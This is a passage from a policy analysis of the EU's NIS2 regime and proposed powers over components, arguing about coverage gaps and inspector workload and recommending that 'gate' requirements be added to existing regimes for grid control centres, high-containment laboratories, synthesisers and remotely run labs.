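The EU's registers and inspectors are more useful because NIS2 is binding, and they would help with grid operators, chemical manufacturers and chipmakers. But the proposed power over components would apply only to companies that NIS2 already covers, so it would not reach a university laboratory or a small synthesiser company. It also targets untrustworthy suppliers and may not cover a trustworthy component that carries out a harmful command. COBALT expects the package to pass no earlier than late 2026 or early 2027, and the final terms may differ. The package could even make gate inspections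 harder, since a company with an EU security certificate would not face extra audits on matters the certificate covers.

Using a broad list would also waste much of the inspectors' time. The American nuclear sector has about 157 other licences for every reactor, so inspectors who worked through the whole sector would spend most of their time in hospitals, factories and universities that have nothing to gate.

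Lawmakers should probably add gate requirements to existing regimes where the inspectors already know the machines, starting with grid control centres and high-containment laboratories. The same law should add entries for synthesisers and remotely run laboratories, because no existing inspectorate would be responsible for reminding lawmakers to add them later.
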